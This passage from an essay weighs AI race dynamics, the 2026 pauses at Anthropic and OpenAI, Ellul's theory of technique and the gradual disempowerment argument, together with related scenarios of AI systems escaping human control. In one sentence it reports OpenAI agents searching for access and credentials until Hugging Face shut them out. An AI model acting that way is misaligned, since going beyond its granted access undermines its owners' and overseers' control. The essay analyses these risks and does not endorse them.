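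President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to the model's assumption that only the first AI matters. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Amodei had made his proposal conditional on China not overtaking the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Both governments reacted as the model predicts, since high enmity in the model makes each side less willing to give up speed.

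Amodei notes in his second essay that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. Neither measure requires a company to slow down.

### Why executives build what they fear

Three years earlier the philosopher Nolen Gertz had used Ellul to explain why companies continue to build AI even though their own executives call it a possible threat to humanity. Writing in Commonweal, he argues that people have stopped using efficiency to serve other values and now judge everything by it, so that a good screenwriter, for instance, is one who writes profitable scripts quickly. People who think this way will see AI as both inevitable and desirable, and will believe its benefits outweigh its dangers. Gertz therefore thinks that how to align AI with human values is the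 wrong question, because the values people now hold gave rise to AI.

Amodei's explanation of his own conduct fits this only partly. He writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The second reason is about rivals, not a love of efficiency. Among the benefits, he hopes above all for cures, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who wants to cure diseases starts with an end and looks for a means to it, which is the order that Gertz says people have lost.

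Gertz's argument applies better to the AI companies' customers. He describes students who see a paper as a means to a degree, the degree as a means to a job and the job as a means to money, so writing the paper themselves makes no sense to them. Demand from these students and their future employers helps make the race worth winning. The race model takes the size of the prize as given, and Gertz offers one explanation of why it is so large.

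The writer Scott Alexander has asked Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part, and thezvi repeats the request. An answer would help to separate the two explanations. If Amodei said yes, his rivals would be the reason he keeps building. In his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will do a great deal of good, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the objection about authoritarian states would disappear if everyone paused, so by his own account competition explains part of his decision to continue but probably not all of it.

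Gertz also reports Ellul's view that politicians cannot interfere with technical development without endangering the state, so real political power passes to technicians. Trump's refusal fits Ellul's view that a state cannot safely hold back, but counts against Ellul's view that political decisions come from technicians. In September the heads of the leading AI companies supported a slower pace, and the president overruled them.

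Gertz denies that Ellul thought people were powerless. On Gertz's reading, human decisions drive technical progress, and Ellul wanted his readers to consider what it would take to decide differently. A voluntary pause is compatible with this milder reading. But the reading doesn't predict whether a company will pause, so the events of 2026 don't support it either.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

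Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh object that talk of an AI race can itself create one. The race model can include this effect, since hostile talk could presumably increase enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing by building trust between groups. Suppose a team leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.25. If speeches about what a rival's victory would mean raise enmity to 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 per cent, although no team's capability has changed.

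The bomb project is a good historical example. Arthur Compton's warning about German bombs helped speed up the American programme, though he had no intelligence to support it. The dropped pledge may be another example. Anthropic told its competitors that it would not wait for them, though by its own account none of them had yet forced it to choose. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and thezvi complains that Anthropic's effort to lead encourages others to race too.

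People can also talk about a race in order to stop it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, said that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, cited the Manhattan Project to warn that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. The companies would also still have much to compete for if nobody called it a race. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

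To the extent that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right that presidents and chief executives can start a race by talking about one, these leaders have some influence over the course of technique, and Ellul is wrong.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic slowed down further in the autumn. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also temporarily stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, so it is harder to explain as a repair than OpenAI's pauses are.

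He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article that also lists four Gemini 4 models Google had released since mid-October. Under the race model, Anthropic could spend six weeks on safety if it had a lead of a few months. Each new Google model that narrows the gap should make the next delay shorter.

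Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and had warned them that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. It released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's announcement. The rise may mean that investors don't punish caution, which is a condition for the race to the top, but funds tracking an index also had to buy the shares that day because the index was adding them.

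Anthropic also adopted a rule that a newly trained frontier model must wait 14 days before it helps with research to make its successors more capable. The rule exempts safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. The race model predicts this gap, because a company that waits falls behind its rivals unless they wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI starts to improve itself, and waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks in total.

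Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals a few hours after Amodei. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and companies could relax these limits as safety techniques improve. They argue that common standards would let careful companies keep developing stronger models without falling behind. Unlike Amodei, they proposed no way to enforce the limits.

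They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' results to encourage others to use it. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify them. If the measure worked, every company would know how close its rivals were. According to the race model, this would make matters worse unless a limit were enforced.

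Neither company proposes to stop, and Ellul would take this as confirmation of his view. Six weeks hardly counts on his scale of decades. But people who worry about losing control of AI care a great deal about how fast it develops, and both companies have shown they can change that pace. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. If it does so after Google has caught up, it will be acting in a way that neither Ellul nor the race model would lead us to expect.

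## The gradual disempowerment argument: losing control without a rebellious machine

In the racing model, disaster comes when the winning company's AI goes wrong. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their society even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Companies, governments and audiences would turn to AI because it was cheaper or better than people, and people would slowly lose their means of influencing institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI risks, describes this kind of loss as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event.

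### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states give people what they want fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without meaning to, because the systems cannot run without people. An employer must offer wages that workers will accept, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook, since no society has ever done without human work.

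In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so workers earn much of the money that businesses compete for. If AI did the work, that money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex work. AI might compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, including the work they would otherwise move into.

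No company has to want this outcome. Competition will push firms to stop checking AI's decisions, as Hendrycks also argues. Employers must follow rules on pay and safety for human staff, but few such rules apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, fewer train for that work, so employers need AI even more.

A government's reasons to look after its citizens would weaken too. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate and cares only about revenue. It is considering a plan to give data centres first claim on electricity, which would raise AI companies' income by 20 per cent and lower everyone else's by 5 per cent. If AI companies earn 10 per cent of the country's income, the plan adds 2 per cent to national income and takes away 4.5 per cent, so the government rejects it. If they earn half, the plan adds 10 per cent and takes away 2.5 per cent, so the government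 accepts it. The decision changes once AI companies earn more than a fifth, although the government's motives stay the same. Real governments also want votes, but Kulveit and colleagues think dependence on citizens may matter even more than elections. They point to states that rely on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and answer to them less.

Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove this limit, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it had any effect.

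The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could sustain a harmful one without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm, though, and it was spread mostly by people.

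### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state may not correct a failing economy, because institutions can use their influence on one another against people as easily as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence the law and attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on the government while it no longer depended on their taxes.

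In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now but have little say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they would be unable to afford necessities, because AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy. In the paper's simplified projection, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might therefore see little reason to object while they had the most power to do so.

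One objection is that people could own the AI and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owners can lose power relative to others, but the aristocrats did not starve. AI owners would lose their livelihood only if the law stopped protecting their property.

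One of several forerunners of this idea is "What failure looks like" (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a sudden takeover unlikely. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a slow catastrophe. For instance, a government might reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime. He also expected training to produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require such patterns.

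Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote in 2021 about "multipolar" failure, in which many AI systems interact and none is in charge. In a scenario that he and Stuart Russell published in 2023, automated companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster. They eventually form a closed "production web" that could keep running even if nobody had wages, because the companies buy one another's products. Since they don't need human workers or customers, they have no business reason to protect people.

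### Ellul's missing feedback

Ellul would reject the claim that people's participation now keeps institutions under control. He thought people took part in institutions without steering them, because technique had already shaped what they wanted and how they worked. He called the methods used to shape people in this way "human techniques". A chapter on his work, also titled *The Technological System*, describes their use in education, counselling and entertainment.

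In his own book of that title, Ellul argues that the technological system lacks feedback, which he defines as correcting an error at its source. For a polluted river, feedback would mean changing whatever polluted it rather than treating the water. His main example is housing built to the most economical standards. The results were socially and psychologically disastrous, but builders put up the same kind of housing for twenty years because too many decisions and too much equipment depended on it. He also cites Concorde and a waste incinerator at Pau, in south-west France, which people felt obliged to finish even after seeing that they were mistakes.

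Ellul accepts that more technique can probably solve some of the problems technique causes, including unemployment and pollution. He thinks it cannot restore spontaneity, moral judgement or the quality of life, because someone would have to bring information about these into the technical process from outside and use it to change that process at its origin. Computers could record much of this information, but only people could judge what it meant and act on it. The people in a position to do so owe their careers and prestige to technique, so he doubts they will.

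According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions get feedback from people. Customers who stop buying, voters who change sides and soldiers who refuse to fire show an institution that it is doing harm and make it harder to continue. Ellul thinks this mechanism had already failed by the 1970s, while Kulveit and colleagues think it still works tolerably well and that AI could remove it.

The evidence favours them. Concorde's American rival was a similar project, and Congress stopped its development after people objected. Oil states are a broader test. They use modern technique as other states do, so if participation made no difference, they should treat their citizens much as other states do. The comparison is rough because oil states differ from others in many respects, and Norway, a democracy before it found oil, remained one.

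The two accounts are most alike on schools. Kulveit and colleagues write that states paid for public education partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They see this as an example of states serving the people they depend on, whereas Ellul would call it fitting people to technique. Both descriptions can be true, since a child who learns to read becomes more useful to an employer and also better able to organize a strike. But if AI did the work, employers and armies would no longer need to fit people to it. Ellul, who feared that technique would absorb people, did not consider what would happen if it no longer needed them.

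In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes a future closer to what Ellul feared, in which an AI much more intelligent than people acts in their best interests. People let it choose their jobs, partners and dinners because choosing for themselves would give worse results. In time they lose the skill of deciding. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a legal guardian decides for someone who cannot, and holds that no reward could make up for the loss.

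Taking good advice does not make people less free, as long as they could reject it. Krook's argument therefore depends on his claim that people will lose the ability to judge for themselves, and with it any real power to refuse. His scenario also shows a gap in Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment as giving people what they want, because a society run by the AI he describes might do that perfectly while nobody in it controlled anything.

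### Whether technology is already out of control

Heystee thinks that writers who fear a future loss of control have missed one that has already happened. He calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. He thinks modern society meets this definition because it pursues efficiency instead of ends that people have chosen. He does not call technique "rogue", because a rogue machine would oppose people, whereas technique conditions them to want what it offers.

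Heystee finds three mistakes in Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence and in those of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Both look for a particular machine that might go wrong, assume that people can still direct how AI develops, and place the danger in the future. Bostrom considers physically confining a superintelligence, for example, which makes sense only if it is in a particular place. Heystee replies that with technique "there is no machine that we could switch off". Ellul (1983), in *Ellul and Technique*, similarly insists that technique is neither the machine nor a collection of machines.

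This is a fair description of Ellul's subject, but it does not address Bostrom's fear that a machine might kill everyone in pursuit of its goal. That has not happened, so Heystee goes too far when he suggests that the future Bostrom warns of is already the present. Where a machine does exist, people can sometimes switch it off or shut it out. Hugging Face, for example, shut out OpenAI's agents, whose search for access and credentials partly fits instrumental convergence. Heystee accepts that a superintelligence could threaten human survival and leaves it to the experts to judge how likely that is. He mainly wants warnings about the future not to distract people from the present.

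His second criticism is more relevant. Bostrom advises giving AI the right goals before it becomes too powerful, but that advice is useless if nobody can influence how AI develops. Heystee expects calls for a pause to have at most a marginal effect. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were short, but executives did choose them.

Heystee's claim about the present also depends on how one defines human interests. If technique has shaped people to want what it offers, they may get what they want and never feel thwarted. Their society would then be aligned by Kulveit and colleagues' definition. Heystee needs a standard apart from people's actual wants, such as what they would choose if technique had not shaped them, but he does not say how to determine what that is. Kulveit and colleagues have a milder version of this problem, since they acknowledge that culture shapes preferences as well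 as reflecting them.

Heystee's point about the missing machine is more useful when applied to gradual disempowerment. If people lose influence through thousands of separate decisions to use AI, switching off one system will not restore it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore predicts that much of the work of managing this risk will come after deployment, in how society integrates AI and makes sure that people's needs are met.

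### Three senses of autonomy

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "autonomous", which can mean pursuing goals, being free of outside causes, or reaching the same outcome whoever takes part. A traffic jam has no goals and results entirely from drivers' decisions, but it will form on a busy enough road no matter who is driving. An AI agent may pursue a goal single-mindedly, yet it depends on developers and electricity, and another agent in its place might act differently.

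| | Pursues goals | Free of outside causes | Same outcome whoever takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | No | No | Mostly |
| Bostrom's superintelligent agent | Yes | No | Partly, since agents with different goals share some subgoals |
| Ellul's technique | No | He both asserts and denies it | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | No | Yes, if only a few people or companies change |

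Ellul is inconsistent about whether outside causes shape technology. In *The Technological System* he writes that technology ultimately depends only on itself and determines its own course. But earlier in the book he says that no technology, "however autonomous it may be", can develop outside an economic, political and intellectual context, and he criticizes writers who forget this.

Winner's discussion of the word "autonomous" suggests a way to reconcile these passages. He traces it to Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous will follows laws it gives itself rather than laws from outside. People expect human will to be the outside law that technology follows, so calling technology autonomous means that human will does not govern it. Wars, budgets and the price of uranium could all affect technique without refuting that claim. To refute it, one would have to show that different people, or the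 same people with different intentions, would have produced a different result.

The outcome depends heavily on how many people change. The space shuttle largely fits Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, and replacing one NASA administrator with another made little difference to the agency's ambitions. If one company refuses to automate, its competitors take its customers and the work is automated anyway. If every company refused, or a law stopped them all, the result would be different. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that individual refusals fail, and they hope that people can act together. Ellul usually goes further and holds that joint action will fail too, because the people acting together will also judge by efficiency.

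The senses of losing control also call for different remedies. Giving a dangerous agent better goals might make it safe, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, someone would also have to preserve people's influence over institutions or find a new basis for it.

### Whether Ellul treats an abstraction as a person

Ellul's critics complain that he writes about technique as if it were alive. He says it pursues its own course, tolerates no judgement and demands that people remake the whole of life. But if "technique" is only a word for what many people do, it cannot want or forbid anything.

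Winner replies that social scientists talk in the same way about "society", "the family" and "bureaucracy", and could hardly do otherwise, because nobody can point to the whole of a bureaucracy at once. He also thinks the lifelike language expresses Ellul's main thesis, that people have put their lives into machines, methods and organizations and have become so much like them that technique now seems to have a life of its own.

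His first reply is correct but limited. An abstract noun does no harm if the writer can restate the claim in terms of people. "Technique tolerates no judgement" could mean that managers overrule or replace engineers who raise moral objections, a claim that a historian could check and might find false. Heystee tries to restate Ellul this way, by writing about people who perform technical operations, but admits that he cannot always do so, especially with autonomy. That is a bad sign for Ellul, because autonomy is the claim that most needs restating.

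Winner's second reply explains why Ellul writes as he does but gives no reason to think Ellul is right. Ellul himself rejects the literal reading. He calls it infantile to talk of machines that live and think, and says that the technological system has no intention or objective.

The language can also hide people who do have power. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, who wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Winner also recalls that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse but is struck by how readily people accepted it. Karl Marx described the factory as a monster but insisted that a capitalist controlled it. Winner thinks Ellul would grant the capitalist a privileged position but no control. Even if that is right, some people profit from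 the system and can make it harder for others to get out of it, as companies do when they lobby against regulation.

*In and Out of Control*, by the philosopher David Roden, tries to keep what is useful in Ellul's theory without the abstraction. Roden argues that Ellul's account of what technique essentially is, which is based on efficiency, conflicts with his account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. For techniques to spread and multiply, people must be able to repeat them in new contexts. A method for recognizing faces, for example, may help one person sort holiday photographs and help a police force find protesters. The method itself doesn't determine its purpose or what counts as using it efficiently.

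Roden therefore drops the essence and keeps the conditions. Techniques may still multiply and escape control much as Ellul described, but there is no reason to think that they impose a particular set of values. This avoids the problem of what counted as efficient in the airliner case. It also weakens Heystee's argument, because a society whose techniques are out of control need not be pursuing efficiency above all else. Roden's version fits gradual disempowerment better, since Kulveit and colleagues say that influence between institutions is neutral towards human values. On this view, people could lose control without anyone or anything setting out to replace their values.

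### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people will react. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and also the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who gives a similar account in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He calls both accounts largely technologically determinist, because in them technical progress sets the course and people mostly look on. Both include only feedback that makes matters worse.

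The total influence people lose to AI depends heavily on whether losses in one system deepen or offset losses in the others. Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence over each of three systems, the economy, culture and the state, by 10 per cent, and every percentage point lost in one system causes a further loss of a quarter of a point in each of the other two. Each system's total loss, L, is then 10 + 0.5L, which comes to 20 per cent. If the further loss is 0.4 of a point, the total is 50 per cent, and at half a point the losses keep adding to one another until people have no influence left. But if every point lost in one system prompts people to win back a quarter of a point in each of the others, the total is less than 7 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the losses to reinforce one another, but do not estimate how strongly.

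Jedlička's examples of resistance include English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He thinks today's threatened workers may organize better, because many are highly skilled. Societies might divide between "AI loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Some people may also become attached to AI companions while others resent being told what to do. He cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak.

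He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The European Union has stricter laws on AI and stronger protection for workers, China's government controls both the companies and what people say about them, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Political decisions have settled technical questions for long periods, as when Parliament passed the Gauge Act in 1846 to end a dispute over the width of British railway tracks. But Parliament was choosing between kinds of railway, and the gradual argument is closer to a claim that the country will have railways at all.

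Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer to the charge of determinism. They attribute the spread of AI to the incentives of companies, governments and individuals rather than to an inner logic of the technology, and they propose ways to change those incentives, such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Jedlička is right to the extent that they largely take continued progress in AI for granted.

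"Gradual Disempowerment" can respond to differences between countries by appealing to competition. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that did not, a point that Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism makes about technology in general. The paper cites another, co-written by Dafoe, which argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This is almost Ellul's automatism, but it depends on competition, so Europe could keep its own rules for as long as it could bear the disadvantages.

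On conflict, Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may resist and lose. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. But he objects that Kulveit and colleagues simply assume an automated security force would hold off a revolution. They give reasons for expecting this, but their case is much stronger for a dictatorship with advanced AI than for a democracy that is only beginning to use it.

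Timing therefore matters to both sides. Strikes work while employers need workers, and protests work best while governments need the police to cooperate. If wages rise before they collapse, people may feel the harm only after they have lost these advantages. Jedlička's best response is that people also act on what they expect. Most of the people who stopped American data-centre projects in early 2026, for example, presumably still had their jobs. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

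He adds that a prediction can turn out false because it alarms people into preventing what it predicts. Kulveit and colleagues could readily accept this, since they say that anticipating the risk might help people avoid it.
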